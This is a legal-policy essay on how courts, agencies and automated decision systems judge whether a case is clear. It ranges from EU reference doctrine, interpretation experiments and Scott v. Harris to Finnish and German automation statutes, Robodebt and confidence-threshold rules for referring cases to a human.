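Some national constitutional courts let parties challenge a refusal to refer. They treat a wrongful refusal as a breach of the right to a lawful judge, because the Court of Justice should have answered the question. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court intervenes only if the refusal was untenable, so a decision that the answer was clear stands even if it is doubtful. Slovenia's Constitutional Court has required the country's Supreme Court to give reasons for refusing, so that the Constitutional Court can check whether an exception to the duty to refer applied.

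The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, can also hear a complaint about a refusal to refer. Under the right to a fair trial, it checks whether the national court gave reasons for refusing. But it expects reasons only if the party explicitly asked for a reference, a limit it applied again in *Gondert v. Germany* in December 2025.

A party can also sue the state for damages, as the airline staff in *Ferreira da Silva* did. The Court of Justice first allowed such claims in *Köbler* (2003), a case about an Austrian professor's pay. Austria's highest administrative court had made a reference and then withdrawn it because it thought an earlier judgment had settled the point. The Court of Justice found that the Austrian judges had misread that judgment and should have maintained the reference, but it did not consider the error manifest enough to make Austria liable.

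Finally, the Commission can take the member state to the Court of Justice. It did so in *Commission v France* (2018), a dispute about the tax on dividends that French companies received through subsidiaries in other member states. France's Council of State had declined to follow a ruling on a British tax because it thought the British system was different, and it had not referred the question. The Court of Justice disagreed with its reading of the law and held, for the first time, that a state had broken the treaty because its highest court failed to refer. The Court relied partly on its own answer to the question, reasoning that if it disagreed with the French judges, they could hardly have been entitled to rule out reasonable doubt.

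This sounds like hindsight, and it would be unfair under an ordinary test of clarity, because a judge can be reasonably sure and still be wrong. It is more defensible under CILFIT, which required the French judges to predict what would be obvious to the Court of Justice, and they predicted badly. Bobek complained of inconsistency, because he thought it had become too easy to bring such cases against a state when the Court had just seemed, in *X and van Dijk*, to relax the test that national judges had to meet.

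Most of these routes for challenging a clarity judgment require someone who has lost a case and has the money and patience to continue. A party who wins because a court misread a directive won't complain that the court should have referred the question. Traders in other countries, where the same directive is now read differently, may never hear of the judgment. The Commission can act without waiting for the losing party, but it chooses which cases to pursue.

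The park has the same gap. The courier will object if the agent calls his bike a clear case and turns him away. But a man whom the agent wrongly lets in on a quad bike has no reason to complain, and the people on the benches don't know there was a decision to dispute. The council would find such mistakes only if the officer regularly reread a sample of the requests the agent had decided alone, including those that drew no complaint.

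## Experiments on people asked whether a text or a set of facts is clear

Readers can rarely tell from a court's opinion why the judge found a text clear. Under Chevron, a judge who found a statute clear at step one might have looked honestly for a second reading and found none, or might have disliked the agency's policy, and the opinion would look much the same. Experimenters can give everyone the same text, vary the question, and compare the answers with the outcome each person wanted.

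### Two ways of asking about clarity

Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, gave disputed statutes to nearly 1,000 law students. One statute set a five-year minimum prison sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had put his LSD on blotter paper. The drug alone weighed 50 milligrams, but the drug and the paper together weighed five grams, so the minimum sentence depended on whether the paper's weight counted.

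When the researchers asked students whether a statute was ambiguous, or whether both readings were plausible, the answers depended strongly on which outcome the students preferred as a matter of policy. The answers did not show this bias when the researchers asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree about the meaning.

Students who felt strongly about a case were much less likely to call its statute ambiguous, provided they were asked for their own opinion. A strong preference for either side can apparently make a text look clear. Two clerks might therefore both call a request clear but have opposite answers in mind. A council would miss this if it checked only whether its clerks agreed on which requests were clear.

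The two questions resemble the two meanings of "clear" that Richard Re found in court doctrines: that the judge is certain, and that other people would predictably agree. The researchers suspect that a student asked whether a text is ambiguous checks how sure she feels, and that what she wants affects that feeling. A question about other readers directs her attention away from herself.

Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) describes how scholars and judges responded to the survey. William Eskridge, a Yale law professor, objected that it repeatedly asked which reading was "better", which students might take as a question about what the law ought to be. If they did, the survey partly measured opinions about what the law should be that its own wording had prompted.

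Frank Easterbrook, the appeals judge, objected that judges read a clause in context. The students did not know that the statute set separate penalties for pure and diluted PCP but counted the whole mixture for every other drug, which suggested that the blotter paper counted too. By his account, every judge who heard the real case, in his own court and in the Supreme Court, thought the statute ambiguous even in context, and they disagreed only about what to do next. He was surprised that so many first-year students had found it clear. Litigation and Trial called this less surprising, because students at that stage have barely begun to learn how to spot a second reading.

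If Easterbrook was right, judges who wanted different outcomes made the same judgment about clarity. People who know the law well can disagree about whether a case is clear, as the critic of routing schemes claims, but they sometimes agree.

Richard Posner, another appeals judge, commented on the rule that courts follow a statute's literal meaning unless the result is absurd. He thought a statute with an absurd literal result isn't clear once the reader understands its context. On that view, the ambulance was never a clear case under the park by-law, and Schauer's check for disastrous results would become part of every judgment about whether a case is clear.

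### Separating a reading from a preference

In a follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011) surveyed over 1,500 law students about the meaning of disputed statutes. Each student said which side should win on policy grounds, ignoring the text, and which reading was right, ignoring policy. Some students judged for themselves which reading better fit the text's ordinary meaning. Others said which reading the drafters had intended, or which one ordinary readers would choose.

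One case concerned a man who sold pornographic videos without knowing that a performer was under 18. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such material, and the students had to decide whether "knowingly" covered the performer's age. Among those who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the text better, but only 37% thought ordinary readers would choose it. Among those who strongly wanted the defendant to win, 11% thought the government's reading fitted better, and 40% thought ordinary readers would choose it.

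Whichever outcome they wanted, about six in ten students expected ordinary readers to side with the defendant. They still disagreed about what those readers would say, but their disagreement no longer followed their preferences. This is some evidence that a judgment can be contestable without being value-laden, as the separate steps of the critic's argument suggest.

The researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern across their cases. The scales for preferences and readings both ran from one to four, with four most favourable to the government. For each one-point increase in preference, students' own readings and their views of the drafters' intent were on average about half a point more favourable to the government. Their predictions about ordinary readers shifted by only a fifth of a point.

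These figures do not prove that preferences caused the readings, because the survey did not assign preferences at random. A student who thinks a statute plainly covers the defendant may want him convicted for that reason. Her preference would then match her own reading more closely than it matched her guess about other people's readings, which is the pattern the survey found.

Even if preferences did cause the readings, that wouldn't show that value judgments are unavoidable, which is what the critic claims. A market trader who wants a sale may misread his scale in his own favour, but the weight of the apples doesn't depend on what he wants. In another of the cases, the question was whether a drug dealer who had offered his gun in exchange for cocaine had "used" a firearm. The students' preferences in that case had no statistically detectable relation to what they expected ordinary readers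 to say. People can apparently answer some questions about a disputed text without their own values affecting the answer.

But somebody still has to choose whose reading counts. In the gun case, most students expected ordinary readers to side with the defendant, whereas the Supreme Court had ruled six to three that trading a gun was using it. Relying on ordinary readers would therefore have produced the opposite answer from relying on judges. The finding that one question produces less biased answers does not show that it is the right one to ask.

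Some reference groups may also be harder to think about impartially. When the researchers asked which reading a court would adopt, the students tended to predict the outcome they wanted. The researchers suggest that people assume judges and legislators share their good sense, but think ordinary readers are slightly less intelligent than they are. This is a problem for the CILFIT test, which requires a European judge to predict what other courts would find obvious. But she knows far more case law than a first-year student, which may constrain her predictions.

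### Readers who overestimate agreement

People can wrongly predict how others will read a text even when nobody cares who wins. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson asked people whether disputed contract terms covered particular situations and how many others would give the same answer. Participants, including judges, overestimated how many others shared their reading, an error psychologists call false consensus.

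Suppose 60 of 100 residents think the courier's cargo bike is a vehicle, 40 think it isn't, and each expects at least 95 of the 100 to agree with him. If the town relied on residents' estimates of agreement instead of a count, all 100 would say the request met its 95% threshold. Sixty would think it clear that the bike must stay out, and 40 that it may come in.

Asking people how ordinary readers would understand a text may therefore keep their preferences from affecting the answer, but they can still mistake their own reading for everyone's. A clerk could make this mistake even if she doesn't care whether cargo bikes enter the park. The council could check her judgment by polling residents about a sample of the requests she called clear. In a 2025 article, Martínez applies a similar check to courts that cite dictionaries or linguistic rules to show that a meaning is plain, measuring how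 closely they match the consensus of ordinary and expert readers.

Choi (2024), in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, measures clarity with software instead of a poll. He distinguishes two reasons a judge may find a text unclear. She may lack the information to choose the best reading, or the text may be indeterminate, in which case more research into the words won't help. To detect indeterminacy, he uses programs that estimate how similar two words are in meaning. Such programs typically turn each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A middling similarity between "vehicle" and "cargo bike" would suggest that the language leaves open whether a cargo bike is a vehicle.

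Choi found that the text in real legal cases was often indeterminate. He also found that the similarity scores varied substantially with the collection of texts they were based on, even when the collections were large and reputable. Tobia similarly found that dictionaries and word counts give different results. Whoever picks the collection in effect picks a reference group, because a cycling magazine and a local newspaper may use "vehicle" differently.

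A similarity score would also fail to flag the ambulance as unclear, because "ambulance" is presumably about as close to "vehicle" as "van" is.

### Judges who should stop at a clear text

Many courts tell judges to consult certain sources only if the text is unclear. According to *If the Text Is Clear* (Samaha 2018), more than forty American state supreme courts apply this rule to legislative history, and about thirty-five apply it to an agency's interpretation. But lawyers usually include these sources in their briefs, so the judge has often read them before she decides whether she needs them. The appeals judge A. Raymond Randolph once asked how anyone could then claim that a judge turned to those sources only after finding the text ambiguous.

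Samaha gave invented cases to about 100 appellate judges to test whether they could ignore these sources. In a case about a trade name, he found little evidence that the legislative record influenced judges who should have ignored it. In a case about election law, he found evidence that an agency's position did influence them, but he could not confirm that they had misapplied the clarity test in order to consider it. A judge may sincerely call the text clear and still be influenced by what she has read, or the extra source may itself make the text seem clearer.

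He also surveyed the judges' general views and found only limited evidence that their readiness to call a text clear was related to how useful they considered legislative history. Like the appeals court data, this result gives little support to Scalia's prediction that judges who distrust legislative history will find texts clear more often.

The park's agent could avoid the problem if the council had software withhold the minutes until the agent had recorded whether the by-law is clear. Samaha points out, however, that reading sources in a fixed order sometimes leaves out useful information, as when the agent misses the disability statute.

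### The chase video in Scott v. Harris

Judges sometimes also have to decide whether facts are clear. In American civil cases, a jury normally decides disputed facts, but a judge may rule without one if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Here too, the judge decides the clear cases and sends the others to a jury.

One night in March 2001, police near Atlanta clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He refused to stop, and they chased him for about nine miles. Officer Timothy Scott then deliberately rammed his car, and the crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. Harris sued Scott for using unreasonable force, and an appeals court held that the case should go on.

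In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court disagreed with the lower courts by eight votes to one. It relied on a video filmed from the police cars, which in its view discredited Harris's account so completely that "no reasonable jury could have believed him". Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented, thought the same video supported the lower courts' view of the facts. The Court put the video on its website and invited the public to watch it.

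Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans drawn at random from an online panel. Participants first read the facts that both sides accepted, then watched the video as if they were jurors. About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified risking his life to end the chase. A similar share thought Harris was more at fault than the police. They were more divided on whether the chase was worth the danger to the public, and 45% thought it wasn't.

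The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the answers of four imaginary jurors who combined traits that often go together.

| Imaginary juror | Harris put the public at great risk of death | Harris more at fault than the police | Scott's use of force justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, conservative white man from Arizona | 93% | 94% | 87% |
| American who is average in every respect | 88% | 79% | 78% |
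| Left-wing white professor from Vermont | 75% | 47% | 42% |
| Liberal black woman from Pennsylvania on modest pay | 67% | 29% | 36% |

All four would probably agree that Harris drove dangerously, but they differ much more over who was to blame and whether the force was justified. The researchers attribute the differences to people's tendency to see facts in ways that suit their group's values. The pattern also suggests that some of the Court's "facts" involved more evaluation than others, since a video can't show how to divide the blame between a driver who flees and officers who keep chasing him.

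In each group the researchers compared, including women, Democrats and black participants, the average answer on the use of force was on the Court's side of the midpoint, though only barely among black participants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe*, a blog post by a lawyer who had worked on the case, therefore overstates the results when it sums up the study as showing that the Court had favoured a conservative white male view. By one standard measure, all the personal characteristics together accounted for between 4% and 14% of the variation in answers to each question. The imaginary jurors differ sharply because the researchers gave them several traits that each shift answers in the same direction.

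The study does not predict a verdict, since real jurors would have heard other evidence and argued with one another, and some might have changed their minds. But the Court had said that the video left nothing for a jury to discuss. If 75% of the public accept the use of force, there is about an 18% chance that all members of a randomly chosen jury of six would agree with the Court before deliberating, and about a 3% chance for a jury of twelve.

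That still doesn't settle whether the dissenters were reasonable. Kahan and colleagues think a large majority is necessary before a judge may call the facts clear, but not always enough. They think it matters that the dissenters shared experiences and values. When a court calls such a group's view unreasonable, it tells the members that the law has no place for people like them, and they have less reason to accept its authority.

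The researchers recommend that a judge who is about to call facts clear first imagine the jurors who would disagree. She can go ahead if she can picture only a few eccentrics, but she should think again if she pictures a recognisable part of the community. She may still end the case without a trial, but she should give a reason that doesn't call those people unreasonable. She could say, for example, that different juries would reach inconsistent verdicts about similar chases, or that legislators should decide when police may chase a driver. The researchers aren't fully persuaded by these reasons, but they prefer them to the one the Court gave.

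A judge could object that sharing values does not make people see a video more accurately. Twenty-five dissenters out of 100 could be mistaken whether they are scattered or all from one neighbourhood. Someone who treats the two groups differently cares about whether people accept the law as well as about getting the facts right. That is a value judgment, and the researchers call the question of whose eyes to believe normative. The Court would still have to decide how much weight to give the dissenters in the survey.

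### Whether judges do better than the public

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and a judge may be better at keeping her outlook out of a legal question. Kahan and others tested this in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), with 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Cultural outlook divided the judges as much as anyone on subjects such as climate change and legal marijuana. But when interpreting two ambiguous legal rules, the judges and lawyers did not favour people who shared their views, while the students and the public did.

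This is the best experimental evidence against the claim that a judge's politics inevitably determine how she reads an unclear text. It also limits what anyone can infer about judges from surveys of first-year students. But the experiment tested how people read a rule, and a judge who reads an unclear rule impartially might still be too quick to call another rule clear.

Katz reports in *Reducing Sympathy Bias* that judges in other experiments responded to personal sympathy. In one, judges decided whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport amounted to forging an identity document. They were more lenient if the man had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant than if he was hunting a thief for a drug cartel. In another, judges decided an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. The defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics changed the rate at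 which they upheld the decision by as much as 45%, while a precedent for or against him had no such effect.

The judges' written reasons in that appeal mentioned only law and policy, not the defendant. The European duty to explain why an answer is obvious may therefore fail to reveal what influenced a judge's decision, because she may leave it out even when she believes the reasons she gives. But in a third experiment, where 61 federal judges decided an ordinary car accident case, sympathy made no difference. Legal training may protect judges from politics better than from pity, but a handful of invented cases is weak evidence for this.

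Katz's own two studies tested whether instructions could reduce the effect. He gave four disputed rules to 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. In one case, someone had left plastic containers of drinking water outdoors, and participants had to decide whether this was littering. Half read that the water was for hikers and half that it was for drug smugglers. The laypeople favoured the more sympathetic person in all four cases, and the practitioners did so in two. Both groups favoured that person less when Katz told them to focus on the rule's plain meaning than when he told them to consider the drafters' intention or the best policy.

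Katz expected that the instruction might work by making the answer clearer or more predictable, but neither clarity nor predictability explained the effect. Attention to the words seems to have helped even where the words did not settle the case. This is hard to reconcile with the student survey, where readings of the ordinary meaning followed preferences about as closely as guesses about the drafters did. Katz's design is stronger on one point because he chose at random who read the sympathetic version, so the readings could not have caused the sympathy.

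Katz had to assume that who will drink the water is irrelevant to a littering charge in order to call the influence of sympathy a bias. Few people would dispute that assumption, but the same kind of fact might matter in the park. An agent that pauses over a sick applicant there might be showing sympathy bias, unless the council has told it to send every "medical need" to the officer, in which case it is following instructions.

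## Finnish and German statutes that say which cases a machine may decide

Finland and Germany have passed laws that specify in advance which administrative decisions, such as tax assessments and benefit payments, a machine may make without an official. An agency then asks whether a case belongs to a permitted category, which should be easier than asking whether the case is clear, although someone still has to decide where the category ends.

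### Finland's test of case-by-case consideration

Finnish agencies automated decisions on a large scale before any general statute allowed it. *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the government bill that led to the present law, describes the legal problems this raised. Parliament's constitutional law committee objected to four earlier bills because they did not define precisely enough what a machine could decide. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who checks whether officials obey the law, found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful because no sufficiently precise legislation supported it.

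Parliament then added section 53e to the Administrative Procedure Act, with effect from May 2023. The amendment, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official may judge whether a taxpayer's reasons justify a deduction, enter the answer, and leave the computer to finish the assessment. The program must follow processing rules based on the law and on consideration given in advance.

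People have to write these rules beforehand. The government explained that this excludes machine learning and other techniques that rely on probabilities, so a Finnish town could not let a language model decide the case of the courier's cargo bike, however high a probability the model gave its answer. A decision that an official signs still falls under the law unless the official has checked its content. In principle, this answers Vos's worry about the judge who approves 1,000 machine decisions.

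An agency looks for matters it can automate by identifying "type cases", which recur with the same essential features and which it thinks it should always decide by the same rule. The easiest type cases come straight from an unambiguous statute. But a type case can also arise under a law that leaves much to interpretation, such as the rules on compensation for traffic accidents, if the agency has come to decide cases with certain features the same way. The agency may also set an income threshold and treat any income above it as meeting a vaguer condition in the law.

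The agency must regard it as clear that the rule will produce a lawful result, and it makes this judgment when designing the system, before the cases arise. Type cases drawn from settled practice resemble Hart's plain cases, where people generally agree in their judgments, except that here the people are the agency's own staff. Their agreement is easy to look up, but they may agree only because they all follow the same internal guideline. Once a program decides these cases, no official will handle the next one and wonder whether the guideline is right.

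The bill would have made the agency's opinion part of the test by allowing automation where nothing required case-by-case consideration *according to the authority's advance consideration*. An earlier draft in Swedish, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, did the same. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 88/2022 vp* (2022), the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee noted that it had previously drawn attention to this clause. The enacted test omits the phrase and requires advance consideration only for the processing rules. This seems to shift the final judgment from the agency to the courts. An agency that had honestly judged a type of case to be routine could have argued that it met the bill's condition, whereas a court applying the act could more easily find that a matter needed individual consideration whatever the agency had thought.

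When a working group consulted the agencies on a draft in 2021, some found its terms too open to interpretation, and even heavy users of automation could not tell whether it would permit the mass decisions they were already making. The Swedish draft also banned automating penalties. The Finnish Government later dropped the ban, reasoning that a penalty whose size has to be weighed already needs case-by-case consideration, whereas a fixed penalty for an easily proven breach does not. A ban would have been easier to apply, but it would have prevented the automation of some of the simplest decisions.

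### How much the Finnish agencies automate

The Tax Administration makes at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about five million of them on individuals' ordinary income tax. Its program sends returns that meet certain selection criteria to officials and decides the rest. Other agencies work in a similar way, but the share of cases decided by machine varies widely. The figures below come from the government's bill or are calculated from its counts, and describe practice before section 53e.

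| Matter | Year | Share decided automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance contributions | typical year | about 99% |
| Customs decisions | 2019 | 91.5% |
| Transfers of electronic mortgage deeds | 2019 | about 78% |
| Social security certificates for work abroad | 2020 | about 36% |
| Old-age pensions | 2019 | about 20% |
| Registration of mortgages | 2019 | about 17% |
| Statements on benefit conditions when unemployment begins | 2018 | about 5% |

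The same land survey office handles both kinds of mortgage business, so the difference between 78% and 17% is partly due to the type of case and not just to the agency's willingness to automate. The table does not show how many decisions were correct. A program that wrongly treats a difficult pension claim as routine raises the automated share as much as one that correctly handles an easy claim.

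The Finnish Forest Centre, which pays subsidies for managing young woodland, automated only what it called clear cases. A case was clear if the application was complete and did not conflict with the centre's electronic records, so nobody needed to ask the applicant for more information. This test detects missing facts but not doubt about what a word in the subsidy law means. The centre let the program approve applications but never reject them, which limited the harm from missing such doubt.

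### The right to a human review

Section 53f entitles a person to a free review of an automated decision about her, either by the agency that made it or by another authority that shares responsibility for the same data. Section 53e forbids a machine to decide the review. According to Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), an English version of the whole act, she has 30 days to ask and must state her grounds. She does not have to show that her case was unclear, so her objection is enough to bring in a human even if the designers thought the answer obvious.

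A right to review is not required when the machine grants a person's request and nobody else is a party. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has also been able to approve requests for review automatically, though an official must issue any adverse decision. These exceptions, like the Forest Centre's practice, rest on the value judgment, probably a popular one, that a mistaken approval is less harmful than a mistaken refusal. They also mean that, like the man the agent wrongly let into the park on a quad bike, people who receive money by mistake are the least likely to bring the mistake to an official's attention.

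The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) shows what an agency has to publish before it starts automating decisions. The centre, which provides administrative services to Finland's employment offices, was automating the statements those offices issue on jobseekers' unemployment benefit. Its program may refer a case to an official if the jobseeker's information conflicts with other records. If a jobseeker submits a statement when invited to comment, an official has to deal with it. For at least five years, the centre must be able to show which rules were used to decide a case and where an official took part.

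The published decision names the official who presented it and the director who approved it, so the people responsible for the design-time judgment can be identified. Nobody may appeal against the decision, however. It lists the processing rules among its supporting documents without setting them out, and gives only examples of what makes the program refer a case. A jobseeker therefore cannot find out exactly what would have sent her case to a person. She also cannot appeal against the statement itself, but she can ask the employment office to reconsider it or appeal against the benefit decision that relies on it.

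### One tax return in Germany

Germany's general provision, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Ludwigs and Velling date the section to January 2017, and Guckelberger (2024) reports in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have since adopted it.

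An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose what to do once the conditions for acting are met. It has a margin of assessment if it may decide for itself whether a loosely worded condition is met, while courts check only that it stayed within limits, as they do with examination grades. Section 35a does not authorise automation by itself, because another law must first permit it in the area concerned. A German lawmaker therefore has to pick at least the field, whereas in Finland the agency picks the matters to automate. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets broadcasters automate notices about the licence fee, but also excludes cases that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

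Taxes fall under a separate statute, the German tax code (AO), which sets a looser test. Section 155(4) lets a computer assess tax unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger notes that social security law has a similar rule and that the administration has discretion over whether to automate.

Suppose a nurse in Kassel files her income tax return online and claims €1,100 for a training course.

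1. Her employer and health insurer have already sent data about her to the tax office. Under section 150(7), the office treats these data as her own statements unless she enters something different in the space provided.
2. The form must also give her a field for anything that she thinks calls for an official. She might write that she took the course to become a midwife and isn't sure it counts as a work expense. Under section 155(4), an entry in this field is cause for an official to deal with the point.
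3. A risk management system, which section 88(5) allows, checks the return against its filters. It might flag the €1,100 as unusually high even if she writes nothing.
4. An official examines whatever the system has flagged. The system must also select enough returns at random for a full check, and officials must be able to pull out others themselves.
5. If none of this has given cause for human handling, the computer issues the assessment. The nurse has a month to object, and the tax office must then examine the whole case again.

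The legislature made the first judgment about which cases are clear when it decided that tax returns were, in general, suitable for automation. The designers of the filters, who work to specifications that the finance ministries agree on, made another when they chose what counts as suspicious. The nurse makes her own when she files her return, and she may know something that no filter could, such as why she took the course. An official judges the return only if one of the others has sent it to him or he picks it himself.

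The nurse needs no legal training to use the field, since she only has to mention her doubt. But a taxpayer who suspects her claim is weak has a reason to leave the field empty. If the filters miss the claim too, the random sample may be the only thing that catches it.

Outside tax law, people can also raise facts that a program would overlook. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, required any authority using automatic equipment to consider such facts if they matter to the individual case. The federal act contains the same duty. This works only if people can tell the authority things that its form doesn't ask about.

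Section 88(5) also requires the designers to consider administrative economy. A filter may therefore let a doubtful €50 claim through because the official time needed to check it would be worth more than the tax at stake. Parliament made that value judgment openly but let the finance ministries decide how much doubt to tolerate. The section forbids them to publish details that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of tax. This secrecy makes sense, because people who knew the limit could claim just under it. But it also prevents voters from debating the figure the way residents of the town could debate 95 in 100.

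### Rules without discretion that still need interpreting

The park by-law leaves the town's agent no discretion. If the courier's cargo bike is a vehicle, it must stay out, and a court could decide for itself whether it is one. Yet the case is unclear. German law has many rules that leave no discretion but still produce unclear cases. For example, the authorities must ban a trader from business if he is "unreliable" and the ban is necessary to protect the public. They also have no margin of assessment, because courts review in full whether the trader is unreliable. Section 35a's exclusions would therefore not prevent a machine from deciding that question. The section's other requirement, that a law must permit automation, does prevent it.

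German lawyers call "unreliable" an indefinite legal term, and they disagree about whether a machine should apply such terms. One argument for allowing it is that the law treats these terms as having a single right answer, which a court can supply if the machine gets it wrong. An argument against is that somebody must still weigh the trader's unpaid taxes against his promises to pay, even if the statute allows no discretion. The second argument seems stronger on the question of clarity, because a margin of assessment concerns whether the agency or the court has the final say, and a question can be difficult whichever of them answers it.

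The exclusions can also cover easy cases. Suppose a statute says that an office *may* waive a fee for hardship, and the office has waived it for every orphan who applied. Section 35a would bar a program from deciding an orphan's application because the office has discretion. Finnish law might allow a program to grant it as a type case. The Finnish test is closer to a test of whether a case is clear, so it leaves the agency more to judge.

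Both laws partly answer the critic. The program that assesses the nurse's tax only applies filters and rules that other people chose, so it makes no contested value judgment. But those people had to decide which cases need individual consideration or give an official cause to step in, and the statutes do not fully define either phrase. A court may later disagree with them. In practice, the regress stops because somebody approves the rules and the program runs, much as the town's agent stops at a fixed score.

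Private bodies can choose categories that are easier to apply. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles only construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, and the parties have to agree to use it. People can tell whether a dispute concerns construction, or whether there will be a hearing, without a theory of what makes a case clear. But two firms in such a dispute can still disagree about whether a roof was "substantially complete", and the category doesn't make that question easier.

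### Robodebt, a category that was wrong from the start

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, treated a difficult kind of case as routine. It looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had annual figures. Without better information, the scheme spread a person's income evenly over the period they had worked or over the whole year.

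Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her total earnings of A$13,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, come to A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she was on benefits. The department then demanded money from her unless she could prove she had not, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

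A program could apply this rule without any doubt about the result, because it only had to divide, and nobody had to interpret a word to decide a case. The scheme's designers were wrong to judge that an average was good enough evidence of a debt. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful, with the government's consent, and in 2020 the government promised to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

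People could dispute a Robodebt demand, but the task fell to those least able to do it, and many paid money they did not owe. A right to human review would have been worth little if the official had applied the same income averaging. The program repeated one legal error across the country, whereas a clerk who misunderstood the benefits law would have made mistakes only in her own files. The repetition did make it easier to identify the people owed refunds.

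Under the Finnish rules, the department would have had to document the legal basis for averaging before it began. This requirement might have stopped the scheme, since government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

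## Confidence thresholds, what they settle and what they leave open

Finnish law keeps machine learning out of automated decisions because machine learning systems work with probabilities. Many engineers would instead let a system act alone whenever its probability of being right exceeds a set number, called the confidence threshold. The town's agent might rule on requests where it is at least 95% likely to be right and refer the rest to the by-law officer. With a threshold, nobody would have to list the permitted categories or define a clear case in words.

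Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, discuss confidence thresholds for civil courts. An algorithm would decide a case if it estimated the defendant's chance of being held liable at below 5% or above 95%, and a human judge would decide the rest. They point out that somebody still has to choose the thresholds, though they grant that the arrangement may seem a sensible compromise.

### Chow's rule

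The standard way to choose a threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow 1970) describes the best rule for when a machine should give no answer. The rule uses three quantities: the probability *p* that the machine's top answer is right, the loss *L* from a wrong answer, and the loss *c* from passing the case to a person.

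If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*, where *L* is the loss from an error. If it refers the case, the loss is *c*. Acting alone is at least as good as referring when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*. If the loss is 1 for a referral and 10 for an error, the agent should act alone when *p* is at least 0.90. If the loss from an error is 50, the threshold rises to 0.98.

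The right threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a referral, so anyone can work out that ratio from the threshold. A threshold of 95% makes sense if an error is 20 times as bad as a referral. If the officer's time and the applicant's wait together cost £15, the council is treating a wrong ruling as a £300 loss, whether or not it meant to. Casey and Niblett's lines at 5% and 95% imply that wrongly holding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly letting one off. They offer the numbers only as an example, but a court that adopted them would be treating the two errors as equally bad.

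The agent does not need to know *p* exactly. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Near the threshold, however, small errors can change the decision. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrongly estimated, and they propose a separate threshold for each possible answer. In practice, the costs are usually unknown too, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018).

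### When one mistake is worse than the other

The town can wrongly permit a request or wrongly refuse one, and one mistake may be worse than the other. Let *p* now be the probability that the by-law allows a request. Suppose the council assigns a loss of 20 to wrongly permitting something, because a child might get run over, a loss of 4 to wrongly refusing, and a loss of 1 to a referral. Permitting has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), which is at most 1 when *p* is 0.95 or more. Refusing has an expected loss of 4*p*, which is at most 1 when *p* is 0.25 or less. The agent refers requests for which *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95.

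Another council might worry more about shutting people out of the park and swap the weights given to the two errors. Its agent would permit at 0.75 or above and refuse at 0.05 or below.

| Probability that the by-law allows the request | Wrongly permitting costs 20, wrongly refusing 4 | Wrongly permitting costs 4, wrongly refusing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Permit | Permit |
| 0.80 | Refer | Permit |
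| 0.50 | Refer | Refer |
| 0.20 | Refuse | Refer |
| 0.03 | Refuse | Refuse |

A request at 0.80 confidence is unclear in one town and clear in the other, although the by-law and the evidence are the same. This gives the critic a very plain example of a judgment about clarity that rests on values.

But the two towns agree about the requests at 0.97 and 0.03. A council that could not decide which mistake was worse could tell its agent to act only when both towns' weightings of the mistakes led to the same ruling, permitting requests at 0.95 or above and refusing those at 0.05 or below. This resembles Fuller's point that a car is an easy case because every plausible purpose of the rule excludes it. The agent would send more requests to the officer, and the council would still have to decide which weightings to include.

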